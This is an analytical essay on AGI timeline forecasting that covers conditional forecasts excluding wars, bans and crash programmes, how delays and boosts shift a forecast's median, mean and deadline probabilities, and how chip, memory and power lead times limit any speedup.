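| 8 years | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 20 years | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 9.25 |

The cap stands in for automated hardware research and an unprecedented speedup in chip production, which the model leaves out. It greatly shortens long gaps but leaves short ones unchanged, which implies that this kind of automation matters most when progress would otherwise take years. That seems right, because AI would then have time to design chips and get factories built.

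The cap is also crude in that, as Halstead describes it, the maximum doesn't depend on why a simulation is slow, although extra chips should help more when the project lacks computing power than when good ideas have become hard to find. The cap may also be too weak. Halstead wrote that accounting for hardware automation would make gaps of more than five years quite unlikely, but his cap removes only half of them. If the model gave such gaps a 40% chance, the capped version would still give them 20%.

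Halstead's other adjustment slows down the fastest simulations. With 25% probability, it sets a minimum gap of six months, on the assumption that unknown serial bottlenecks would take at least that long in total. Otherwise, it makes no allowance for them. Serial bottlenecks are steps that have to happen one after another and that extra AI workers can't shorten. The group had recently found one that its model had ignored, the time needed to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, and Halstead suspected that there might be others.

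The minimum, which allows for retraining, can add at most six months to the fastest simulations, or a month and a half on average across all simulations, because it applies to only a quarter of them. The cap can remove many years from the slowest simulations. For this stretch of AI development, then, the usual asymmetry is reversed, and there is more room for speedups than for delays.

But that holds only if nobody intervenes. Halstead's cap depends on the August forecasts' assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments banned further development as soon as the Automated Coder appeared, expert-level AI could be twenty years away, no matter how good AI had become at designing chips.

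## The case for forecasting without political and economic shocks

Some forecasters estimate when AGI would arrive if there were no bans, wars or crash programmes. The AI Futures Project took roughly this approach in August 2026, when it decided to assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. It thought such a forecast would be more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. It also edited its supplementary materials, which had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns.

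A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 if nobody intervenes, but forecasters expect an alarmed government to prevent it half the time, so they publish 30%. The government sees 30% and decides not to act, which puts the chance back at 60%. A forecast that leaves out the government's response avoids this problem. Lifland and colleagues used their November 2026 forecast this way, arguing that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, companies should urgently pause or slow frontier development, and countries should then reach an international agreement.

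Conditional forecasts also let people forecast only what they know about. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the AI researchers they surveyed may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI progress. For example, someone who knows how quickly AI is getting better at coding may know nothing about the risk of conflict over Taiwan.

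Leaving out political and economic shocks also makes technical disagreements easier to settle. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. People can check his argument without first agreeing on the risk of war.

### The unexplained adjustment of 2025

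The 2025 forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic shows what can go wrong when forecasters mix political and economic shocks into their forecasts. Their models left out wars and government slowdowns. Their final forecasts allowed for geopolitics and macroeconomics, but they published no explanation of how. One critic worked through the forecast's method and code at great length but didn't discuss the final forecasts because there was no reasoning to examine.

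Lifland added two or three years to his models' medians, but a reader who thought war over Taiwan more likely than he did couldn't tell how much of that was an allowance for war. She might count the war twice if she added her own allowance, or leave it out if she didn't. If the forecast clearly assumed no war, she would know to add her own.

### What the conditions exclude

Surveys of AI experts used conditions like this long before 2026. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote a 2011 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom that asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Their own survey, which 170 people answered in 2012 and 2013, asked respondents to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Grace and colleagues used the same words in 2023.

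These conditions are one-sided, like Lifland and Jurkovic's list of exclusions. A respondent who follows the wording exactly should ignore the chance of a world war but allow for a state crash programme. It isn't clear whether she should ignore the chance of a ban on large training runs, which would stop some AI research but not most science.

The 2023 survey provides only weak evidence of how much the condition matters. Grace and colleagues attached it to their question about when machines will outperform people at every task, but not to their question about when every occupation will be automated. The median forecast for the second question was 69 years later than for the first. They say that respondents who expected major disruption to science could conceivably account for the difference.

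Disruption probably can't explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. The forecast for all tasks reached a 10% chance in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so it would be at about 30% in 2037 if it rose in a straight line. The forecast for all occupations was only 10% in 2037. Disruption alone would explain this difference only if respondents expected it to prevent about two thirds of the cases in which the machines would otherwise arrive within fourteen years. The questions also differed in other ways. People answering the one about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific workers, and the survey paper suggests that some may have been thinking of physical work, or of employers adopting the machines. A better test would put the same question to two random groups and include the no-disruption condition for only one of them.

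Müller and Bostrom's survey excluded disruption, and the forecasts still had a long late tail. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

"As fast as is technically feasible" is harder to interpret than the survey condition. Taken literally, it assumes a crash programme with almost unlimited public money, because a government could technically pay for one, even if the forecaster gives such a programme only a 5% chance. The forecast would then describe the earliest possible arrival date, and the real date would very probably be later even without bans or wars.

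The AI Futures Project probably doesn't mean this. Its example of the assumption is that no government intervenes to slow AI down. Its model doesn't describe a crash programme either, because growth in computing power and research staff slows in later years. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explains that companies can't keep up the current rate of growth for more than a few years. In a crash programme, the state would step in at that point.

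In November, Lifland and colleagues instead assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". This assumption fits the model better but excludes fewer events. Neither a war that destroys chip factories nor a stock market crash is a deliberate slowdown of AI, so on a strict reading the forecast allows for both.

The table shows whether each condition, read literally, includes each of three shocks. "Included" means the forecaster should allow for the shock according to how likely it is.

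| Condition | War that destroys chip factories | Legal ban on AI development | State crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011: no global catastrophe halts progress | Excluded if it is a global catastrophe | Included | Included |
| Müller and Bostrom, Grace and colleagues: no major negative disruption to science | Excluded | Unclear | Included |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025: no government slowdown or serious supply disruption | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
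| AI Futures Project, August 2026: as fast as technically feasible | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026: no substantial deliberate slowdown | Included | Excluded | Included |

All five exclude at least one kind of derailment, but none clearly excludes a crash programme. A forecaster who wanted an even-handed condition could assume that governments neither restrict AI nor fund it beyond current plans, and that no war or depression occurs.

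### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

Predicting what will actually happen requires accounting for the excluded shocks. The forecaster lists scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping, then estimates the probability of each scenario and the probability of AGI by a given date in that scenario. Multiplying the two probabilities for each scenario and adding the results gives the unconditional probability of AGI by that date.

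For example, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, presumably also assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The table below starts from 50%, the middle of that range. Its other estimates are invented for illustration.

| Scenario | Probability of scenario | Chance of expert-level AI before 2028 | Contribution |
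|---|---|---|---|
| No substantial deliberate slowdown | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Slowdown starts in mid-2027 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Slowdown starts in early 2027 | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | About 39% |

Allowing for a slowdown lowers the forecast by about 11 percentage points. If the technical forecast is 35% instead of 50%, and the chances in the other two rows change in proportion, the total is about 27%; with a technical forecast of 65%, it is about 51%. Someone with these views about politics would therefore still learn more from settling the technical question.

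The table has no row for a crash programme because the November condition already allows for one. A reader who took the August condition literally would have to add a row for ordinary commercial progress, give that row most of the probability, and assign it a lower chance of AGI by the date.

This calculation can go wrong if governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose expert-level AI would arrive before 2028 in half of all cases if nobody slowed it down. Governments delay it past that deadline in 40% of these fast cases and do nothing in the slow ones. The chance that it arrives before 2028 is then 30%, because every slowdown happens in a case where AI would otherwise have arrived in time. Since the overall chance of a slowdown is 20%, multiplying 50% by the 80% chance of no slowdown would wrongly give 40%. The calculation needs the chance of a slowdown when AI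 is about to reach expert level, which may be much higher than the overall chance.

To get an unconditional median, one repeats the calculation for later dates until the total reaches 50%. Adding an average delay to the conditional median generally gives a different answer.

### Dates that lose their conditions

Few readers will do any of this, and many will mistake a conditional date for an unconditional prediction. Forecasters themselves sometimes omit the condition. Lifland and colleagues state their assumption about deliberate slowdowns in the text, but in their full title they write that the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI research on AI, looks like it "will happen in 2027 after all". Kokotajlo's announcement, which Zvi quotes, also gives the year without the assumption.

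News coverage then repeats the date. In China, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) kept the condition in the body of the article, but the headline included only the claim that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive the following year. The *AI 2027* scenario had received similar coverage. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, a Romanian article based on reporting in the Guardian, mentioned that the scenario was only one possibility. But its headline said the expert behind the scenario had changed his mind, and the article presented the early 2030s as a revised date for fully autonomous coding. The AI Futures Project complained about this confusion of a most likely year with a median.

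If governments slow AI down and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, many people will conclude that the forecasters were wrong, even if their technical forecast was accurate, and will take their next warning less seriously.

Defenders of conditional forecasts can reply that readers misunderstand unconditional forecasts too, and that those misunderstandings are harder to correct. A reader who missed the condition can go back and find it, but nobody can recover a technical forecast from a single date that includes an unstated allowance for politics. Forecasters could also publish both numbers, along with the probability of a slowdown, which connects them. Zvi gives a practical reason to want both when he warns against plans that need more time than 2027 would allow, and also against plans that fail if nothing happens in 2027. None of this excuses headlines that omit the condition, since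 "unless someone slows it down" would add only five words.

A conditional forecast is also harder to prove wrong. If a pause begins in March 2027, nobody will know for certain whether a superhuman researcher would have appeared by December without the pause. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting intermediate events. When the AI Futures Project checked *AI 2027* against events in August 2026, it estimated that real progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Its August model failed a similar check within three months. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the fastest in the group, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimates imply that AI was doing so.

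Leaving out shocks becomes harder to justify the further a forecast extends. Lifland made a related point to AXRP about writing scenarios. If some very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one is 52% within two years and 97% within ten.

The same applies to wars, bans and crash programmes, though they are much rarer. A forecast for next year can reasonably assume none of them will happen, because that is probably true. But the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey had to imagine science continuing without major negative disruption for about 63 years to reach their median 90% date of 2075. The 63 years up to 1975 included two world wars and the Great Depression.

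## What bounded gains and unbounded delays do to a median, a mean and a probability

When forecasters allow for wars, bans and crash programmes, the effect on their forecast depends partly on whether they publish a median, a mean or a probability. The same shocks can make the mean arrival date later and the median earlier.

Suppose a baseline forecast gives a median wait of 8 years until AGI and follows a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. This shape suits waiting times, which can be very long but never negative. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.8, AGI has about a 68% chance of arriving between 3.6 and 17.8 years from now and a 10% chance of taking more than 22 years. The long tail raises the mean to about 11.0 years. These figures and the shock probabilities in the examples that follow are only illustrative.

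### A delay of 20 years and a delay of 200

The next case adds a 10% chance of a derailment that delays AGI by a fixed number of years. The table shows the wait in years for delays of different lengths. The 90th percentile is the date by which there is a 90% chance that AGI has arrived.

| Length of the delay | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 11.0 | 8.0 | 22.3 |
| 2 years | 11.2 | 8.2 | 22.5 |
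| 5 years | 11.5 | 8.6 | 23.0 |
| 20 years | 13.0 | 8.9 | 28.3 |
| 200 years | 31.0 | 8.9 | 200.5 |
| Endless | Not finite | 8.9 | None |

The mean rises by a tenth of the delay, so it has no upper limit. The median, the date by which half the probability has accumulated, rises by less than a year and then stops. If a delay lasts longer than about 8.9 years, AI arrives after the median in every world the delay affects, so lengthening the delay further doesn't move the median. The median still depends on how likely such a delay is.

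Statisticians meet the same effect when they ask how far bad data can distort an estimate. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, replaces a small share of a bell curve with arbitrary values. The median moves most when all of those values are on one side, but even then it moves by a limited amount that depends on the size of the share, while the mean can move by any amount. Loh also shows that, for a bell curve, no estimator in a broad class has a smaller worst-case bias than the median.

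Forecasters shouldn't always prefer the median, however. A 200-year ban would be a real event with consequences, unlike a bad data point, which is usually a mistake. A foundation that has promised to fund a research group every year until AGI arrives should budget using the mean, because each extra year costs it money. The mean doesn't help a student who wants to know whether she will finish her degree before AGI.

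The length of very long delays also doesn't affect the 90th percentile, but only if they have less than a 10% chance. With a 9% chance of the 200-year delay, the 90th percentile is about 50 years, and a 2,000-year delay would give the same result. Raising the chance of the 200-year delay from 9% to 10% moves the 90th percentile to about 200 years. Forecasters who publish a late percentile therefore need to be careful about small changes in the probability of a long ban or a ruinous war.

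### Adding a boost

We keep the 10% chance of a 20-year delay and add a 30% chance that the pace of AI development doubles today, which halves the wait. We assume that at most one of the two happens.

| | Baseline | With the possible delay | With the possible delay and boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 11.0 years | 13.0 years | 11.4 years |
| Median wait | 8.0 years | 8.9 years | 7.2 years |
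| Chance of AGI within 3 years | 11% | 10% | 17% |
| Chance of AGI within 20 years | 87% | 79% | 82% |

Compared with the baseline, the two shocks together make the mean slightly later and the median earlier. By 7.2 years from now, AGI has arrived in about 45% of the worlds with no shock and 77% of the worlds where the pace has doubled. The first group has 60% of the probability and the second has 30%, so together they supply the half needed for the median. The worlds with the 20-year delay supply nothing yet. (If the two shocks were independent and could both happen, the median would be 7.4 years and the mean would still be 11.4.)

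About a 16% chance of doubled pace, rather than 30%, is enough to return the median to 8 years, whether the delay lasts 20 years or 200. Returning the mean to 11.0 years takes a 36% chance of doubled pace if the delay is 20 years. If the delay is 200 years, even a certain doubling isn't enough, because it would lower the mean by only 5.5 years, while a 10% chance of the delay raises it by 20.

Long enough delays make the mean later, however large the boost. Suppose AGI arrives today with 90% probability, and in the remaining cases a derailment delays it by more than about 99 years. The mean is then later than the baseline mean of 11 years, even though AGI very probably arrives today.

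The argument that delays have no upper limit can therefore justify a later mean without any estimate of the boosts, provided the forecaster gives a sufficiently long delay some fixed probability. To justify a later median, the forecaster has to compare how likely delays and boosts are, and how many arrivals each moves across the median date. This seriously limits the argument, because most published AI timelines give medians.

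### When AGI may never arrive

An endless delay is easy to include in a median. Let d be the probability that a derailment prevents AGI forever, and let F(t) be the baseline probability that AGI arrives within t years. If the derailment is equally likely in fast and slow worlds, the probability of arrival within t years falls to (1 − d) × F(t). The new median is the date at which this equals one half, so:

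F(new median) = 0.5 ÷ (1 − d)

With d at 10%, the new median is the date at which the baseline reaches 55.6%, which is 8.9 years in the example. A 20% chance of an endless delay moves it to 10.3 years, a 30% chance to 12.6 and a 40% chance to 17.3. At 49% it is almost 42 years, and from 50% onwards there is no median, because AGI is at least as likely never to arrive as to arrive. The shift is also larger when the forecaster is more uncertain at the start. A 10% chance of an endless delay would move the median from 8 years to 8.5 if the standard deviation were 0.4, to 8.9 if it were 0.8, as in the example, and to 9.5 if it were 1.2.

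The rule also applies to real forecasts. When Toby Ord divided Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast into presidential terms for Forethought, the figures implied a 63% chance of expert-level AI by January 2033 and a 76% chance by January 2037. If that forecast makes no allowance for an endless ban, adding a 20% chance of one would move the median from 2030 to about January 2033. Moving it to January 2037 would take about a 34% chance. A forecaster who thinks a permanent ban is a serious possibility can therefore justify moving the median several years later, but only by giving the ban a substantial probability, because its endless length doesn't move the median any further.

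Other percentiles follow the same rule, with 0.9 in place of 0.5 for the 90th. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder a year and a half later and his 90th percentile 23 years later. If his starting forecast was roughly lognormal, the chance of an endless derailment would have to be about 12% to explain the first shift and about 5% to explain the second. A 12% chance would also have left him with no 90th percentile, because the Automated Coder would have less than a 90% chance of ever arriving. His adjustment looks more like a general slowing of the work, which fits the reasons he gave.

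One way to handle "never" is to ask about it separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked an expert panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the unconditional median must be later. By the rule above, it is the year in which the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%. This is approximate because the two median answers may have come from different people.

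Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who will never die of their disease. *On estimating the time to statistical cure* describes models that divide patients into a cured share, π, and an uncured share who would all eventually die of the disease if nothing else killed them. If S(t) is the share of uncured patients still alive after t years, the share of all patients still alive, ignoring other causes of death, is π + (1 − π) × S(t), which eventually levels off at π instead of falling to zero. In an AI forecast, π corresponds to the probability that AGI never arrives.

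That share is hard to estimate. *No cure for cure models* warns that evidence of a cured group has to come from the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate because few patients may remain under observation by then. AI forecasters have no observations of the tail, so they can't tell from data whether a strict ban would last for 80 years or forever. The difference doesn't affect an 8-year median, but it does affect the mean. A forecaster who wants a mean can avoid the problem by publishing the probability of "never" alongside the mean for the cases in which AGI arrives.

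### The chance of meeting a deadline

Many people want to know the probability of AGI by a certain date rather than when it will arrive. If the baseline probability is p, derailments can lower it by at most p and boosts can raise it by at most 1 − p. Boosts therefore have more room to change the probability than derailments do when p is below 50%, and the reverse is true above 50%.

The 2043 estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is a clear example of a low baseline. It puts the technical odds at 1.1%, which five possible derailments (wars, bans, pandemics, depressions and delays caused by AI itself) reduce to 0.4%. Suppose a boost would raise the technical odds to 20% and leave the derailments as likely as before. A 9% chance of that boost would raise the average technical odds to about 2.8%, and the 38% chance of avoiding every derailment would bring the overall probability back to roughly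 1.1%. An unlikely boost can therefore offset all five derailments, even if success would remain unlikely with the boost.

If the technical odds are 80%, the same derailments reduce the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 to 30%. Even a boost that was certain to happen, and that made the technical steps certain to succeed, would raise it only to 38%. No boost can fully cancel the derailments for anyone whose technical odds are above 38%, unless it also makes the derailments less likely. (Someone that optimistic should probably use lower derailment odds, though, because they are likely to expect AGI well before 2043.)

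Let p be the baseline probability of meeting the deadline, d the chance that shocks derail a project that would have met it, and r the chance that they rescue one that would have missed it. The two effects cancel when r = d × p ÷ (1 − p). If d is 10%, r must be 2.5% when p is 20%, 10% when p is 50% and 40% when p is 80%. A low baseline makes the required chance of rescue much smaller, but shocks could still lower the probability of meeting the deadline, since rescues may be harder than derailments.

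The same forecaster will give AGI a low probability of arriving by an early deadline and a high probability of arriving by a late one. In the example with both shocks, the chance of AGI within 3 years rises from 11% to 17%, while the chance within 20 years falls from 87% to 82%. For a deadline about 12 years away, the effects of the two shocks cancel. Together, the shocks make both very early and very late arrival more likely, which is easy to miss when asking whether the whole forecast should "lean later".

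Such probabilities affect decisions about long projects. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years. He explains for Forethought that a book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no risk of being too late. A 10% chance of a ban starting today would cut the chance of transformative AI within five years to 18% and raise the book's remaining value to 82%.

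### Skew that the baseline already includes

Slowing work down by a given factor moves the finish date more than speeding it up by the same factor. With 8 years of work left at the current pace, doubling the pace saves 4 years, while halving it adds 8. A tenfold speedup saves 7.2 years, while a tenfold slowdown adds 72.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the pace doubles and a 25% chance that it halves. In the lognormal example, the mean rises from 11.0 to 12.4 years, but the median stays at exactly 8 because the two changes move equal amounts of probability across it in opposite directions. A forecaster could easily look at the longer delays in this forecast, conclude that shocks favour delay, and add another year or two, which would count the same lopsidedness twice.

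The effect on the median depends on whether speedups and slowdowns are equal as ratios or as percentages. Doubling and halving the pace are equal as ratios, since one undoes the other, and giving them equal chances doesn't move this median. A 50% rise and a 50% fall in pace are equal as percentages, but the rise saves 2.7 years of an 8-year wait while the fall adds 8 years. Giving each a 25% chance moves the median to 8.5 years. Forecasters who say they treat speedups and slowdowns equally should therefore specify which kind of equality they mean.

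Admitting more uncertainty also makes the mean later. If the forecaster in the example raises the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.0 and keeps the median at 8 years, the mean becomes 13.2 years. That is slightly later than the mean with a 10% chance of a 20-year delay, although the forecaster has added no derailment. The chance of AGI within 3 years also rises, from 11% to 16%. Kokotajlo told readers of the AI Futures Project that he made this kind of adjustment in December 2025, keeping his model's median but increasing his uncertainty in both directions. The small chance he gave to there still being no AGI in 2050 came partly from that widening, so it doesn't show that he thought shocks favoured delay.

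To avoid counting a delay twice, a forecaster has to know why the baseline has a long tail. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, already slows the growth of computing power and labour, partly because of limits on investment. Someone who adds a separate allowance for falling investment should include only the fall beyond what the model already assumes. Most of the effect of a war that destroys chip factories would be additional, because a gradual slowdown in growth doesn't describe it well.

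Evidence that AGI is further away can also widen a forecast without any shock. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should probably reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder, but might increase it if timelines appeared longer, partly because of this slower growth. Moving the median of such a forecast later therefore also lengthens its late tail. A forecaster who then lengthens the tail again to allow for slow growth counts the slow growth twice.

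### More time means more exposure

A derailment has to happen before AGI arrives, so a longer baseline gives it more chances. If the risk is 2% a year, the probability of a derailment is 6% within 3 years and 33% within 20 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate about a 63% chance that at least one of five independent once-a-century events happens within 20 years. Over 3 years, the chance is 14%.

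The effect on the median grows faster than the baseline. The table uses a 2% yearly risk of a derailment that never ends and the same lognormal shape for each baseline.

| Baseline median | Chance that the derailment comes before AGI | New median |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 2.05 years |
| 8 years | 18% | 8.9 years |
| 20 years | 37% | 28 years |

Making the baseline ten times longer makes the shift more than a hundred times larger, increasing it from less than three weeks to over eight years. In the middle row, the derailment has an 18% chance of coming before AGI but moves the median only as far as a fixed 10% chance would, because many of the derailments come late, in worlds where AGI wouldn't have arrived until after the median anyway.

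Two people can agree about the yearly risk of war and still need very different allowances for it if one expects AGI in two years and the other in twenty. Adding the same three years to both forecasts before combining them would be far too much for the first and too little for the second.

Trends also become less reliable over longer periods. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted. The group runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but acknowledges that a dramatic departure from the model becomes more likely the further it extrapolates. This supports wider forecasts for later dates in both directions, since a trend can also break upwards.

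However, a constant yearly risk is a poor model of bans if governments are most likely to act when AGI is close. A two-year forecast would then include much of the same political risk as a twenty-year one, compressed into a shorter period. A constant rate makes more sense for wars and pandemics with causes unrelated to AI.

Exposure also affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive if it arrives at all. With an 8-year baseline and a 2% yearly risk of permanent derailment, the median among the worlds where AGI does arrive is about 7.2 years. This is earlier than the baseline, even though the only shocks are delays, because fast projects are more likely to finish before a derailment. Experts who became more worried about permanent bans could therefore give earlier dates when surveyed about the year AGI will arrive, assuming it does.

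A longer baseline also increases the possible gains, because a boost can save at most the time between the floor date and the baseline date. It gives governments more time to start a crash programme too, so both kinds of shock matter more as the baseline gets longer.

In the original example, doubling the pace saves 5.5 years on average without a floor and 5.2 years with a floor 3 years away. In the example with both shocks, the floor doesn't change the median of 7.2 years, because worlds where AGI arrives before the median count as early whether it takes one year or three, and derailed worlds count as late whether the delay lasts 20 years or 200.

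A floor limits the median only when the two are close. If a forecaster's median is 2 years away and AGI can't arrive for another 18 months, no boost can bring the median forward by more than 6 months, while a derailment today could delay AGI by decades. Even so, a 2% yearly risk of derailment moves the median later by less than three weeks. Moving such a short forecast much later requires a high probability that something stops AI development almost immediately.

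## How far chips and power cap a speedup, with and without state mobilization

Before an AI company can use more computing power, manufacturers have to make processors and memory and join them into finished chips, and someone has to build a data centre and supply it with electricity. Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the slowest step determines when the new computing power is ready.

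Making chips in an existing factory takes only months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that manufacturers make a chip's logic dies, which do the calculations, about 16 weeks before the chip ships, and package them with memory about 8 weeks before it ships. The long waits start when customers want more chips than existing factories can make.

The table gives rough lead times for expanding each part of the supply chain. Most come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from 2025, and the rest from statements and plans that chip companies made public in 2026. (A gigawatt, or GW, is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

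| Expansion | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips from existing factories | About 6 months |
| Machines for printing advanced chips | 12–18 months, longer when the maker is sold out |
| Upgrade of an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| New factory for advanced chips | 3–5 years |
| More wafers for memory chips | At least 4–5 years |
| Large data centre | 1–2 years |
| Data centre using more than 1 GW | Usually 1–3 years, sometimes 4–5 |
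| Large power station | 2–3 years, but 2–6 in the past |

### Factories, machines and packaging

C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, told analysts in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. There were "no shortcuts", he said, according to the chip industry website SemiWiki. On that schedule, a factory that a government paid for at the end of 2026 would produce few chips before 2030. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC expects to start volume production at new factories in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one, which is quicker than building a factory but reduces its capacity for the older chips.

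Advanced chip factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and one can cost $300 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML takes about 22 weeks to build and test a machine and is trying to cut this to 15 or 16. But in July 2026 ASML was nearly sold out for 2027. In the transcript *ASML Holding NV*, the company's managers told analysts that they were taking many orders for 2028 and that some customers wanted to order for 2029 or 2030.

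A new customer therefore spends most of the wait in a queue. A government could move a favoured chipmaker to the front, but other chipmakers would then get their machines later. ASML would have to expand to supply more machines in total, and it is doing so by about 30% a year. ASML (2026) reported capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* forecasts about 85 in 2027 and possibly 110 in 2028. In April ASML had planned for 60 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, so three months of very strong demand raised its plans by only about five machines for each year.

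Packaging has expanded much faster. CoWoS, TSMC's method for joining logic dies and memory, was the tightest bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI puts TSMC's capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* forecasts 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, about nine times the 2023 figure, with the gap between supply and demand shrinking from 20% to 10% during 2026. Money can remove some bottlenecks within two or three years, though another part may be scarce by then.

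### Is memory or power the tightest step?

As packaging became easier to get, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarce. AI chips use HBM to hold data close to the processor and deliver it quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025, but only about 11% of advanced logic wafers. They could therefore get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but there were almost no other HBM buyers left to outbid.

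In March 2026, the chairman of SK Group, which controls the largest HBM maker, SK Hynix, said the memory shortage would probably last another four to five years. He estimated that wafer supply was more than 20% below demand (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*). In August, when construction began on a factory in Indiana, SK Hynix's chief executive also said he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030 (Eastmoney, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026). The company gave a similar forecast in October (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, Fortune, 2026).

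SK Hynix benefits when customers fear a shortage, because they then sign long contracts. By October it had sold more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in advance. Its forecast also assumes that AI companies keep spending, and investors doubted this enough that its shares were down just over half from their peak earlier in the year. If spending fell, the shortage could end before anyone built more factories.

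The claim that supply will grow slowly is more reliable than the claim about 2030. New memory plants from Samsung and Micron aren't due until 2028. But memory makers can produce more HBM from the same number of wafers by making less ordinary memory, and they have been doing so, leaving less for phones and computers. SK Hynix planned to build an HBM packaging and testing plant between April 2026 and the end of 2027. A government that prioritized AI over cheap phones could probably get somewhat more HBM within two years.

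Some people think electricity has replaced chips as the main constraint. A new data centre may have to wait for a grid connection, and one that generates its own power still needs turbines and transformers, which have been in short supply. Ganglani reports that investors are worried about delays in data-centre construction. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 GW, has a lead time of four to five years.

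However, power had not stopped the fastest companies from growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in 2025 to 1.9 GW, and cites forecasts of 5 to 6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. Buyers are also competing for memory, which they would have less reason to do if most new chips lacked power. During 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut the delay between receiving hardware and earning money on it from about three months to a few weeks. Worldwide, memory looks like the tightest constraint at the end of 2026, though power may still be the tighter limit for a government that wants a single enormous data centre.

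### New chips and chips already installed

Lead times limit how fast new chips arrive, but a government could reassign chips that are already running. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, and the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the total. The rest did other work, such as recommending videos and running smaller companies' models.

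If the five developers had half of the world's 16 million AI chips, pooling them would give a single project nearly five times the computing power OpenAI had. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so the increase would equal roughly 13 months of growth. Taking every AI chip in the world would equal about 19 months.

AI companies can also shift chips between tasks without government involvement. Denain and Wu point out that the training run that produces a named model comes only after many experiments and discarded models. If that final run uses a tenth of a company's research compute, the company could make the next run several times larger by doing fewer experiments, but it would learn less about how to build the model after that.

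Baseline forecasts already include some reallocation of chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, for example, projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's total grows 2.25-fold and the company's share grows 1.5-fold. A forecaster who adds a boost for pooling chips should exclude the share that leading companies would have gained anyway.

Pooling chips will also achieve less as the leading companies grow. Epoch AI calculates that if the two leaders started with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. If one company had 40%, taking over everyone else's chips would multiply its computing power by only 2.5, which equals about eight months of growth at a rate of fourfold a year.

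After that, the leaders could grow only about as fast as chip production. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. As of October 2026, there was no statistically significant sign of a further slowdown.

### What money can change in 2, 5 and 15 years

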